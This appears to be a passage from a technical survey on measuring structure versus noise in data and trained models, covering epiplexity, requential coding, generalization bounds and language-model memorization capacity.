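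Restricting models to a family makes a string's structure depend on the family chosen. Vereshchagin and Shen construct strings that have a simple, well-fitting model, but not one that is a Hamming ball. Epstein adds that it is hard to show that restricted curves are any more informative about real strings. The standard proofs that these curves can take many shapes use halting information to construct their examples, so these strings, too, are ones nobody will encounter in practice.

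A second proposal in the survey allows only "strong" models, meaning those that a short program can compute from the data, where the program must halt on every input. For some strings, this condition excludes the groups from the list but keeps a natural model such as "all strings with this beginning". However, any model with a short description passes, since a program can ignore the data and print the model. For ordinary data, the group from the list has a short description, so the condition doesn't exclude it. Bloem and colleagues point out that the set containing only x passes too.

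Aaronson and colleagues needed a measure that would be large for half-mixed coffee and cream, with its swirls, and small before and after mixing. Sophistication stays low throughout, because a short program with random choices can simulate the cup, and the set of outcomes about as probable as the observed one takes very few bits to describe. They therefore smoothed the states of a simulated cup and estimated the complexity of each smoothed state from its compressed file size. When the simulated particles interacted, the estimate peaked at a value comparable to the width of the cup. This measure is easy to compute, but somebody has to decide in advance which details to blur.

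In practice, statisticians use the minimum description length principle. They choose a limited class of models and a computable code for them, then look for the shortest two-part code in that class. Epstein's example is the class of Markov chains, which predict each binary digit from a fixed number of preceding digits. A chain that uses j preceding digits has 2^j probabilities to specify. The table below applies this class to a string of 1,000 alternating digits, assuming that each probability takes 10 bits.

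| Digits the chain looks back | Model (bits) | Data (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 1 | 20 | about 1 | about 21 |
| 2 | 40 | about 2 | about 42 |

The best Markov chain looks back one digit, which is enough to capture the alternation. For a million digits of π, as far as anyone knows, looking further back never saves as many bits as it takes to encode the extra probabilities. The shortest code in this class therefore treats the digits of π as noise, whereas the ideal split treats them as structure. Markov chains also cannot compress some strings that have short programs, so data can be evidence against them.

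The method is not guaranteed to find all the structure in the data. Any regularity that the chosen class cannot express counts as noise, and using 5 or 20 bits to encode each probability instead of 10 would change how many bits of a string count as structure. A language model's architecture also limits which predictors it can represent, so any count of the structure it finds in its training data depends on the architecture and on how researchers encode its parameters.

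## What changes when the learner has limited computing power?

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a split for learners with limited computing power. It uses the best two-part code among programs that run within a fixed time. The length of the model in that code is the data's epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), and the length of the data part is the data's time-bounded entropy.

### The definition

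Let X be the data, drawn at random from some distribution, and let T be the largest number of steps a program may take. A model is a program P that can do two things within T steps. It can compute the probability it assigns to any given string, and it can generate random strings with those probabilities. The best model, P*, minimizes

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over all the data that might have been drawn. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are the two terms at this minimum:

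S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log2(1/P*(X))]

Suppose X is a string of n fair coin tosses. A program of small fixed length c can assign every string the probability 2^(−n), which gives a two-part code of n + c bits. The data part must average at least n bits under any model, because the source has n bits of entropy, so the best model takes at most c bits. Coin tosses therefore have almost no epiplexity, and their time-bounded entropy is about their full length. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

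The time limit excludes the list model that made the unrestricted theory almost trivial. Running that model requires waiting for an enormous number of other programs to halt, which takes longer than any realistic time limit allows.

Averaging over draws also makes the choice of programming language matter less. In the language that adds 1,000 bits to the description of larger sets, the model that gave the shortest total description of a million coin tosses was a copy of them. A copy doesn't help describe a new draw of tosses, so their epiplexity in that language would be only about 1,000 bits.

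Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit to sophistication would not work, because an interpreter with a timer could again serve as the model for every string. Epiplexity avoids this by requiring a model to compute probabilities. The interpreter's probability for a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the random inputs that produce it, and computing this sum generally means searching through far too many inputs.

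### Pseudorandom keys

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of k random bits into n bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that its output looks like noise to any learner that runs in polynomial time, meaning that it takes at most some fixed power of the input's length in steps. The output's time-bounded entropy is at least n − 2 − nε bits, and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. Here ε is the largest advantage any polynomial-time test can have in telling the output from coin tosses, and it shrinks faster than one over any power of k.

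The proof shows that a good model could be used to test whether a string came from the generator. Suppose a fast model can shorten some n-bit strings by at least 20 bits, so it gives each of them a probability of at least 2^(−(n−20)). Probabilities add up to one, so there are at most 2^(n−20) such strings, and coin tosses produce one at most about once in a million tries. If the generator produced them noticeably more often, the model would be a fast way to recognize its output, which contradicts the definition of the generator. Adding up the possible savings of every size gives an average saving of at most about one bit, plus nε, so a longer model would never save more bits than it adds.

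If the keys in the corpus of sums and keys come from a 256-bit seed, nearly all of their 128,000 bits are noise for a learner with limited computing power, compared with only 256 under the ideal split. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, though modern cryptography depends on it.

The result also requires the seed to be part of the random draw. If the seed is fixed, the data is always the same string, and a program containing the seed and the generator predicts every key. All the information is then in the model. Training would be no more likely to discover the seed than before, but the definition limits only the best program's running time, not the time needed to find that program.

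### How much structure is guaranteed?

Pseudorandomness also helps to show that some data has more than a constant amount of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues consider data made of m random bits followed by a scrambled version of those bits, which is more than four times as long and depends on a secret m-bit key. A model that stores the key can predict the scrambled part completely, so describing the data takes about 2m bits, m for the key and m for the random part. To a fast learner without the key, the scrambled part looks random.

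Any one model can do well for only a tiny share of the possible keys, and there are few short models. So for long enough data, there is some key for which no model of up to about log2 m bits does well. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), the epiplexity of such data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length.

This guarantee is weak, because for a trillion bits of data it comes to fewer than 40 bits of structure. The claim that ordinary text has far more rests on experiments with trained networks.

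The proof also shows that "structure" can include a random string like the key. The key follows no rule, but it is worth storing because it predicts the rest of the data. As under the ideal split, a date of birth that appears often enough also belongs in the model. The measure therefore separates useful bits from useless ones, and the useful bits include some memorized facts.

### Three cellular automata

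Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to measure epiplexity. Each automaton is a row of cells that are 0 or 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

They took rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the final row from the starting row. The networks ranged in width from 16 to 512 and in depth from one to nine layers. Searching all programs is impossible, so they considered only trained networks and estimated their description lengths with a requential code, which records how a teacher picks training samples. The estimates are for 100 million tokens of final rows.

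| Rule | Next state of a cell | Training loss | Structure | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | Falls fast, then levels off | Little | Little |
| 30 | Its left neighbor's state, flipped if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | Does not fall | Almost none | Nearly the maximum |
| 54 | Its own state, flipped if either neighbor is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Much | A medium amount |

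Rule 15 is easy because each step shifts the row one place and flips every cell, so after 48 steps the row has shifted 48 places and the flips have cancelled out. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, so a network can keep improving by learning more about them. A learner with unlimited computing power could run the rule, so it would find only a few bits of structure and no noise in any of the three datasets.

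But a limited computing budget is enough to run the rule. Computing one row takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, so at one token per cell the whole test set takes about 5 billion. A network with a million parameters, well within the range of sizes in the experiment, performs about 200 trillion operations to evaluate the same test set once. A short simulation program would easily fit within that budget and leave no noise. By the formal definition, rule 30 therefore has almost no time-bounded entropy at these budgets, given the starting row.

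The experiment therefore measured what counts as noise for transformers trained in this way. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture among their sources of error and expect such errors to require only minor corrections in most cases. For rule 30, the correction would remove the whole result. Their other experiments support the narrower reading, because transformers learned to predict rule 30 when it ran for only four or eight steps. In a footnote, they suggest restricting the definition to models that a given training procedure can reach, which would describe the experiment better.

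In one of the four-step runs, up to five cells were hidden at the start of a 32-cell row. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually fell to h bits, but the computing needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with trying all 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells and dropping those that conflict with the part of the final row already seen. Estimated epiplexity also rose with h. Producing this data takes only the rule and an instruction to delete some cells, but predicting it also requires working backward to infer the hidden cells. A learner with limited computing power may therefore need a longer program than the one that produced the data.

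Chaotic systems mix structure and noise in a similar way. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict solutions of the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, so far ahead that tiny errors in the starting point would have grown about ten-trillion-fold. Giving the network the starting point to limited precision barely changed the loss. But the network still learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time and roughly how often it visits each part.

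### When more computing means less structure

With a larger computing budget, the total length of the best two-part code can only shrink or stay the same, because every program that was allowed before is still allowed. How that length is divided between the two parts is less predictable.

The model part usually grows with computing power. Finzi and colleagues combined a scaling law for language with an estimate of model length and found that, at small compute budgets, epiplexity (the amount of structure learned) grows as compute to the power of about 0.19. Ten times the compute would then give about 55% more structure and shrink the excess of the noise over the irreducible loss by about 15%. For a fixed amount of data, the structure eventually levels off, at a higher value for larger datasets.

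The opposite can happen when the learner has enough computing power to run a short but slow program. In chess, a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but it would take far too long. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. The explanatory post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives a similar example from mathematics. A short program can try all possible texts and list every theorem that a proof checker accepts, but a learner with less time needs a longer program that stores recurring patterns of proof.

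Finzi and colleagues produced such a reversal with rule 54, this time run for 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others, which they call looped models, wrote out every fourth row along the way, so each prediction covered only four steps. Writing out these rows takes extra computing and adds to the code length.

At small budgets, the direct networks had the shorter total code, and their estimated epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the looped networks had the shorter code, and both the total length and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. The researchers think the direct networks had probably been learning more and more about the traveling patterns and their collisions, while the looped networks could simply simulate the rule. Networks that wrote out only two, four or eight rows had no advantage over the direct ones.

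The looped networks, unlike the direct ones, also had the intermediate rows in their training data, so the experiment doesn't show that more computing power alone would have led training to the short program. Finzi and colleagues consider such reversals uncommon. They accept that a simulation of basic physics might model natural data with a much simpler program, but no physical observer would have enough computing power to run it.

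*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) adapts the measure to financial markets and also proves that the measured structure need not rise steadily with computing power. The paper calls its version "not a universal scalar" because it depends on the computing budget, the class of models, how the data is represented and the prediction task.

How much a model has learned therefore depends on these conditions. Some dependence on the budget is reasonable, since an encrypted message is noise to anyone who can't break the code. But it can make comparisons between learners misleading. The looped networks predicted rule 54 with a shorter total code but had less measured structure, so the networks that learned the rule better scored lower on structure.

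### Does more structure make a model more useful?

Finzi and colleagues hoped that models trained on data with more epiplexity would learn more that they could reuse on other tasks, though they stressed that this isn't guaranteed for any particular task. Seven months later, a group that included two of them still called this link "largely untested". In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. Estimated epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tasks that the models had not been trained for, while the size of the models' weights had a correlation of only 0.01. With only five data points, however, the 0.88 correlation is borderline significant (p =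 0.05).

They then built a method that chooses training text to increase estimated epiplexity. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy over ten tasks was 43.3% with the new method, 42.8% with the best earlier method, and 42.2% without selection. In the smaller models, the new method and the earlier one were practically tied, at 39.5% and 39.4%.

In a further experiment, Su and colleagues rewarded one model for generating text that raised another model's estimated epiplexity. Training on this text increased the second model's average score on language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7, but text from a generator that had not been trained with this reward already increased it to 76.0. They call these results preliminary and acknowledge that they maximized a practical substitute for epiplexity, with no proof that this maximizes epiplexity itself.

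Another substitute has a clearer weakness. Zhang and Levin proposed a quick score for training image models, based on how a simple observer predicts the model's internal representation of each image. For a given overall strength of the observer's fitted weights, the score is highest when the weights are spread evenly over many directions. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves that two representations can have identical scores even when one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing. The score depends on how widely information is spread, regardless of which image features it describes.

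In their experiments, the representation that an observer could predict best was not the most useful. One training objective reduced the observer's error on held-out images by 84% and led to 3.3% accuracy in classifying images. Another reduced the error by only 19% but led to 7.0% accuracy. The training runs were short, and accuracy was poor throughout. The criticism applies to the quick score used to approximate epiplexity, not to its definition, but anyone who uses epiplexity in practice has to rely on some such approximation.

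### The best program and the trained network

Epiplexity is a property of a data distribution at a given compute budget, so it has the same value whether or not anybody trains a network on the data. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as a "static, in-principle quantity", separate from the learning process. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines a different quantity for what an agent has learned, the information that its internal state contains about the hidden structure of its environment. When that structure is inaccessible, the paper doesn't try to estimate this quantity and uses two-part codes instead.

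A particular network can learn less structure than its data contains, for example if training stops too early. It can also store more bits than the best program would. Suppose a network trains on the corpus of sums and keys many times and memorizes all 1,000 keys. The best program for fresh corpora, with new accounts and new keys, contains the rule for addition and no keys, so the corpus has low epiplexity. But the network still stores 128,000 bits of keys, and anyone who knows an account name may be able to get its key from the network.

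The experiments don't test this case. In nearly all of them, Finzi and colleagues trained each network in a single pass over fresh data, where memorized keys would not lower the measured loss. Su and colleagues left the smaller kinds of text out of their five-way comparison because training on them would have required several passes, and their estimate assumes that every token is new. The results show that datasets can differ in how much structure they offer a learner, but not how much of a trained network's content is structure and how much is memorized noise.

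## How can the structure in a trained network be counted in bits?

Nobody can search all programs for the best model of a corpus, so researchers look for a short description of a trained network instead. The length of any valid description is an upper limit on the information in the network. Some methods give a limit that is thousands of times too high.

### Counting and rounding parameters

The most direct way to describe a trained network is to list its parameters. For a network with 100 million parameters at 32 bits each, the list takes 3.2 billion bits, whether the network was trained on an encyclopedia or on ten sentences.

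Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, counted the bits needed to send the labels of 50,000 small photographs to someone who already has the photographs. With ten possible labels, sending them without a model takes 166,000 bits. Sending a trained network first, at 32 bits per parameter, takes more than 428 million bits, and even a heavily compressed network takes more than 14 million.

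Quantization shortens the list by rounding each parameter to one of a few values. With sixteen values, each parameter takes 4 bits, and good methods can round this coarsely with little loss of accuracy. But at any fixed precision, the length is still proportional to the number of parameters, whatever the network has learned.

One could instead measure how coarsely the parameters can be rounded before the loss rises by a fixed amount. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* for public language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The networks needed finer rounding as training went on, so this measure does respond to learning. Over much of training, the number of distinct values they needed rose linearly with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how little the parameters can vary without raising the loss.

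Sensitivity to rounding is a poor measure of how much a network has stored, because it also depends on other things, such as the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that rounding does more harm to models trained on more data, and suggested that these models might pack more information into their parameters. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, traced most of the effect to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the harm from rounding stayed fairly level over about ten trillion tokens of training, then jumped when the developers lowered the learning rate. In the paper's own models, with 160 million parameters, rounding did about as much harm after 10 billion tokens of training as after 100 billion.

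### Sending the data instead of the network

Prequential coding transmits a trained network without sending its parameters. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it. They repeat this with each later batch, using the updated networks. By the end, the receiver has the data and a trained network identical to the sender's.

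The length of this prequential code is the total loss on all the batches, each measured just before the network trains on it. This total is the area under the curve of loss against training data. For the 50,000 photographs, Blier and Ollivier got a code of 45,300 bits, about a quarter of the length needed without a model. Their network classified 93.3% of new photographs correctly.

This method is harder to apply to text, because most of the code describes the text itself. As with any loss, the expected code length is the data's entropy plus a KL divergence (here called the approximation error), each summed over training. The entropy term keeps growing even after the network stops learning.

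This made-up example uses five batches of 1,000 tokens from a source with an entropy of 3 bits per token. There are 256 possible tokens, so an untrained network needs 8 bits per token. All figures are in bits per token.

| Batch | Loss before training on it | Entropy | Approximation error | Excess over the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
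| 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 9 | 6.5 |

The prequential code takes 24,000 bits, of which 15,000 are entropy. To estimate how many bits are in the network, researchers often subtract the code length of the same data under the final model. If the final model's loss is 3.5 bits per token, the 5,000 tokens take 17,500 bits, which leaves 6,500 for the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this remainder as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss.

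The remainder gives sensible results in two simple cases. Five more batches at 3.5 bits would add 17,500 bits to the prequential code and nothing to the remainder. If the tokens were random, the loss would stay at 8 bits, the prequential code would take 40,000 bits, and the remainder would be zero.

### Why the subtraction is only a heuristic

The subtraction relies on a theorem that, up to small terms, the Kolmogorov complexity of the network equals that of the data and network together, minus that of the data given the network. Losses give only upper limits on those last two quantities, and the difference between the limits isn't an upper limit on the network's complexity. For example, in the run on random tokens, the subtraction gives zero, but each update may have left traces of those tokens in the parameters, and describing the exact parameters could take many bits.

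There is also no 6,500-bit message from which a receiver could rebuild the network. Finzi and colleagues add that even if a program of that length existed, it might take much longer to run than the training did, which would exceed epiplexity's time limit.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supports the subtraction in one case by proving that the remainder is, on average, at least as long as a description of the parameters in a code that gives short descriptions to parameters the training procedure often produces. The proof applies when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly but many different sets of labels could have led to the same parameters. The result can fail when the network underfits or memorizes strongly. This limits its use for language models, because a model trained in a single pass is far from fitting its data perfectly,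 and strong memorization is the case we most want to measure.

In their tests on 540 image classifiers, the remainder had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and held-out loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the parameters. They haven't tested language models.

When a network trains on the same data repeatedly, the choice of which loss to subtract also matters. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final model's held-out loss instead of its training loss. They designed the measure for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, but it applies equally well to the corpus of sums and keys.

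Suppose one network learns to add after seeing 100 sums, a second memorizes the 1,000 answers on later passes through the data, and a third memorizes the 1,000 keys. Sending each answer takes 11 bits until the network can predict it, and sending each key takes 128 bits. Later passes don't lengthen the prequential code, because the receiver already has the data.

| What the network has acquired | Bits left after subtracting training loss | Bits left after subtracting held-out loss |
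|---|---|---|
| The rule for addition, after 100 sums | about 1,100 | about 1,100 |
| A list of the 1,000 answers | about 11,000 | about 0 |
| A list of the 1,000 keys | 128,000 | 0 |

Subtracting held-out loss therefore removes strings that are useless elsewhere, and the difference between the two columns estimates how much the network has memorized. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected value is zero for random labels if the network's held-out loss stays at chance. The value can be negative if training worsens predictions on new data. However, it is still a difference between two losses, not a code for the network.

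### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a valid code for a trained network that doesn't include the entropy of its training data. The receiver doesn't need any particular text, because other text with the same statistics would train the network about as well. The sender only has to specify how that text differs from what the network can already generate.

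The method uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The receiver ends up with the student. The teacher, usually a network of the same design that trains on real data, stays with the sender. Each step works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver hold identical students and use the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidate batches.
2. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule under which the chosen batches have the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.
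3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate.
4. The receiver regenerates the batch from its number, and both train their students on it.

Suppose the data consists of the letters A and B. The student gives each a probability of ½, while the teacher gives A a probability of ¾. The sender picks letters by going down the student's list, accepting every A and a random third of the Bs. On average, three quarters of the accepted letters are As, which matches the probability the teacher gives A.

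The transmitted number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. In this example, that is 0.19 bits per letter, compared with 0.81 bits to send one particular letter drawn from the teacher. The full limit is KL + 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits per message, which for a batch of 1,000 letters is 189 bits plus about 20 of overhead. If the teacher and student make identical predictions, only a few bits of overhead remain.

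Measuring the code's length doesn't require sending it, which would be impossible in practice because the sender would have to search about 2^189 candidates to find the right batch. Instead, Qiu and colleagues draw each batch directly from the teacher, train the student on it and add up the KL divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the compute of ordinary training, or about 1.33 times if saved copies of the teacher already exist.

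The total is roughly the area between the student's and teacher's loss curves on real data. In the made-up example, suppose the student's loss is higher than the teacher's by 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per token over the five batches. The code then takes about 1,000 bits plus at most 90 of overhead, compared with 24,000 for the prequential code and 6,500 for the remainder. In a single pass over the corpus of sums and keys, the keys would add almost nothing to the total, because neither network can predict a new key and their predictions for it hardly differ.

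### How short are the codes?

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on transformers with 100 million parameters, trained for 2 billion tokens on web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, or small images. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. Qiu and colleagues shortened the requential code further by averaging the teacher's parameters over recent steps, and by occasionally resetting the teacher to a copy of the student and retraining it until it outperformed the student again.

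The finished codes were shorter than the 400 million bits that 4-bit rounding would need. The prequential codes were longer than the full list of parameters at 32 bits each. Even the remainder after subtraction was much longer than the requential code. Finzi and colleagues had also found that the remainder was typically several times as long, although the two estimates ranked datasets similarly.

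For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, about the best ratio for a fixed computing budget, the code takes around 1 bit per parameter. That is well below the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter that other experiments suggest a network can store. The code also takes fewer bits per parameter as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar trend using the heuristic subtraction. In its fit, a model with four times as many parameters held only about twice as much information.

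Larger models can even have shorter codes in total. Qiu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary web text and found that the larger the model, the fewer bits it needed to reach the final loss of the smallest model plotted. Groups of two, four or eight networks that average their predictions also needed fewer bits than a single network to reach the same loss. Larger models learn more from each token, so the teacher has to supply less information.

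This doesn't prove that larger models learn simpler functions. The code uses the student's own predictions to encode its training data, so a larger student also makes more computing power available for the encoding. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small model might have a shorter code if a larger one helped compress its training data.

They also compared datasets of 5 billion tokens each, training a model on each for a single pass. Requential coding gave short codes for random strings and repeating strings, longer ones for images, and the longest for text, although text has lower entropy per token than images. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because it includes their entropy. Of the methods that produce a valid code, only requential coding separated structure from noise here, but the model had little chance to memorize noise in this test.

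### From a short code to a limit on memorization

A short code for a model limits how far its training loss can fall below its held-out loss. Suppose somebody picks a model before seeing any data, and its loss on each example lies between 0 and Δ. The probability that its average loss on n independent examples is more than g below its true average is at most exp(−2ng²/Δ²).

Training picks the model after seeing the data, and among enough candidates, some will fit the data by luck. Code length limits the number of candidates, since at most 2^L models can have codes of L bits. Let δ be the total probability of error we accept, and allow each model a share of δ·2^(−L). The shares add up to no more than δ, for the same reason that Shannon's codewords cannot reserve more than all binary strings. Solving for g gives a PAC-Bayes bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

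held-out loss ≤ training loss + Δ·√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With a million examples, losses between 0 and 1, and δ = 1%, a model with a 1,000-bit code has a gap of at most 0.019, and one with a 100,000-bit code has a gap of at most 0.19. The agreed coding scheme must not depend on the data, but the choice of model can.

Successive tokens of text are not independent, so language models need a different version. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues proved one, which Qiu and colleagues use in the form

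held-out loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C

Here V is the number of possible tokens, C is roughly L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. With 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of about 50,000, a code of 1 bit per parameter gives a gap of at most 0.64 nats without the Σ term. At 4 bits per parameter, the same terms add up to 2.0 nats, about as large as the loss of a good language model. The requential bound was tighter than the 4-bit one in the experiments on compute-optimal models, even though Qiu and colleagues favored the 4-bit bound by assuming that rounding does no harm. For text split into characters, the guaranteed maximum gap fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters.

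The bound compares the loss on each actual token with the average loss over the tokens that could have followed the same training text, which is a narrower comparison than "held-out loss" suggests. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that good predictions in the contexts the model trained on don't strictly guarantee good predictions on new documents.

A short code also limits memorization directly, because a model described in L bits cannot reproduce many more than L bits of random keys. For example, a model with 100 million parameters at 1 bit per parameter takes a code of about 100 million bits, which would have room for about 780,000 keys of 128 bits. This limits only the total, so any particular key could still be among those memorized.

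### When the data repeats

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model for many passes over the same 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but the code grew longer while the number of distinct tokens stayed the same, so the penalty in the bound rose faster than the loss fell. The bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, which predicts a growing gap between training and held-out loss.

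The bound gets the direction right, but its lowest point comes much too early. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), which also used repeated web text, held-out loss kept improving until roughly 9 to 14 passes, and larger models reached their minimum sooner. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) likewise found that repeating 200 million tokens first lowered held-out loss and then raised it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the harm from repetition grew more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to distinct data. A bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so its lowest point need not be where the actual loss is lowest.

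The delay also means that some of what a model learns after the first pass is useful on new text. The growing code therefore includes structure as well as memorized noise, and its length doesn't show how much of each it contains.

After many passes over the corpus of sums and keys, the teacher has memorized the keys. A student that hasn't yet learned a key gives the correct one a probability of about 2^(−128), so choosing a batch that contains it takes about 128 bits. If the teacher has learned to add, choosing batches with correct sums also takes bits until the student can add too. The requential code adds the bits for keys to the bits for sums. It separates structure from noise in a single pass because the teacher has had no chance to memorize the noise, but repeated data gives the teacher that chance.

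### The student and the original network

To measure an existing network (the teacher), researchers have to train a student to imitate it. The code describes the student exactly but the teacher only approximately. The student learns from a limited sample of the teacher's output. If an account name never comes up in that sample, the student won't learn its key, even though the teacher stores it. A short code for the student therefore doesn't guarantee that the teacher has memorized little.

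The code also depends on the whole course of training. If a student learns French and then forgets it while training on computer code, the bits that taught it French stay in the message. Qiu and colleagues point out that the code can only grow, and they leave open how to remove forgotten information. Its length is therefore an upper limit on what remains in the final student, and can be well above the true amount if the student forgot much during a long run.

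## How many bits does a model hold about its training examples?

The length of a code for a trained network includes both the general patterns the network has learned and what it has stored about particular examples. To measure the second part separately, researchers need to compare the network with another model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use a reference model that represents the general distribution of the data. If the trained model predicts a training example better than the reference model does, they call the difference, in bits, unintended memorization.

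### The definition

For a training example x, unintended memorization is

mem(x) = K(x | R) − K(x | R, M)

where R is the reference model, M is the trained model, and K is again the length of the shortest program that outputs x, given the models after the bar. The difference is the number of bits that M saves for someone who already has R.

Morris and colleagues estimate these lengths from the probabilities that the models give x. The first length is log2(1/p_R(x)), the reference's total loss on x. For the second, the sender can use whichever model predicts x better, so the length is log2(1/max(p_R(x), p_M(x))). If the trained model predicts x worse than the reference, the estimate is zero.

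In the corpus of sums and keys, the reference can add but has never seen the accounts. It needs 128 bits for a key. A trained model that gives the correct key a probability of one half needs 1 bit, so it has memorized 127 bits. The reference needs almost no bits for the answer to a sum, so a trained model can save almost none. Because the measure compares only predictions, the answers don't count as memorized even if the trained model can't add and has only stored a list of them.

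### Filling a model with random strings

Capacity is the largest number of bits about its training data that a model can store. To measure it, Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens. They drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the models had no rule to learn. Because the experimenters know the true distribution, they can use it as the reference. Under that distribution, each token takes 11 bits and each string takes 704. If a model encodes the training strings in fewer bits, it must have stored information about them.

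As the dataset grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold 3.6 million bits, enough for about 5,100 strings of 704 bits each. If it trains on 100,000 such strings, it still holds 3.6 million bits in total, an average of 36 bits per string.

These models used 16 bits for each parameter. When Morris and colleagues doubled this to 32 bits, the mean capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data.

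Results like these are lower limits on what a network could hold, because a better training procedure might store more.

### Why other estimates differ

A year earlier, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that models can store 2 bits per parameter. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people with randomly chosen birth dates, universities, employers and other details. They counted the bits their models stored about the names and details, ignoring the loss on the filler words between them. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits. When models had seen every fact 1,000 times, the best results were at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

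In most of these experiments, each fact appeared in many different wordings, and the models could later answer questions about it. Morris and colleagues measured their 3.6 bits on exact strings, and this difference may explain part of the gap. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training did not noticeably harm the stored facts, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

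Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with junk text. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. When they put a special token in front of the useful text, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. A model trained on web pages may therefore store far fewer bits of any particular kind of fact than expected from its parameter count.

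*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the number of facts a model can store is proportional to its size, and that the number stored levels off only after about 1,000 passes over the data. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier measurements partly for their training time. Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so their models saw each example fewer times when the dataset was larger. Basareh and colleagues instead showed their models every fact up to 40,000 times, tuned the training settings extensively, and looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a whole set of random facts.

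Basareh and colleagues found that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the network, much faster than a fixed number of bits per parameter would allow. This result leaves out the parameters in the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each token. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, and each entity had its own token. The smallest model that learned it had about 321,000 parameters, all but 4,600 of them in the table. When they counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, close to the figure from the biographies.

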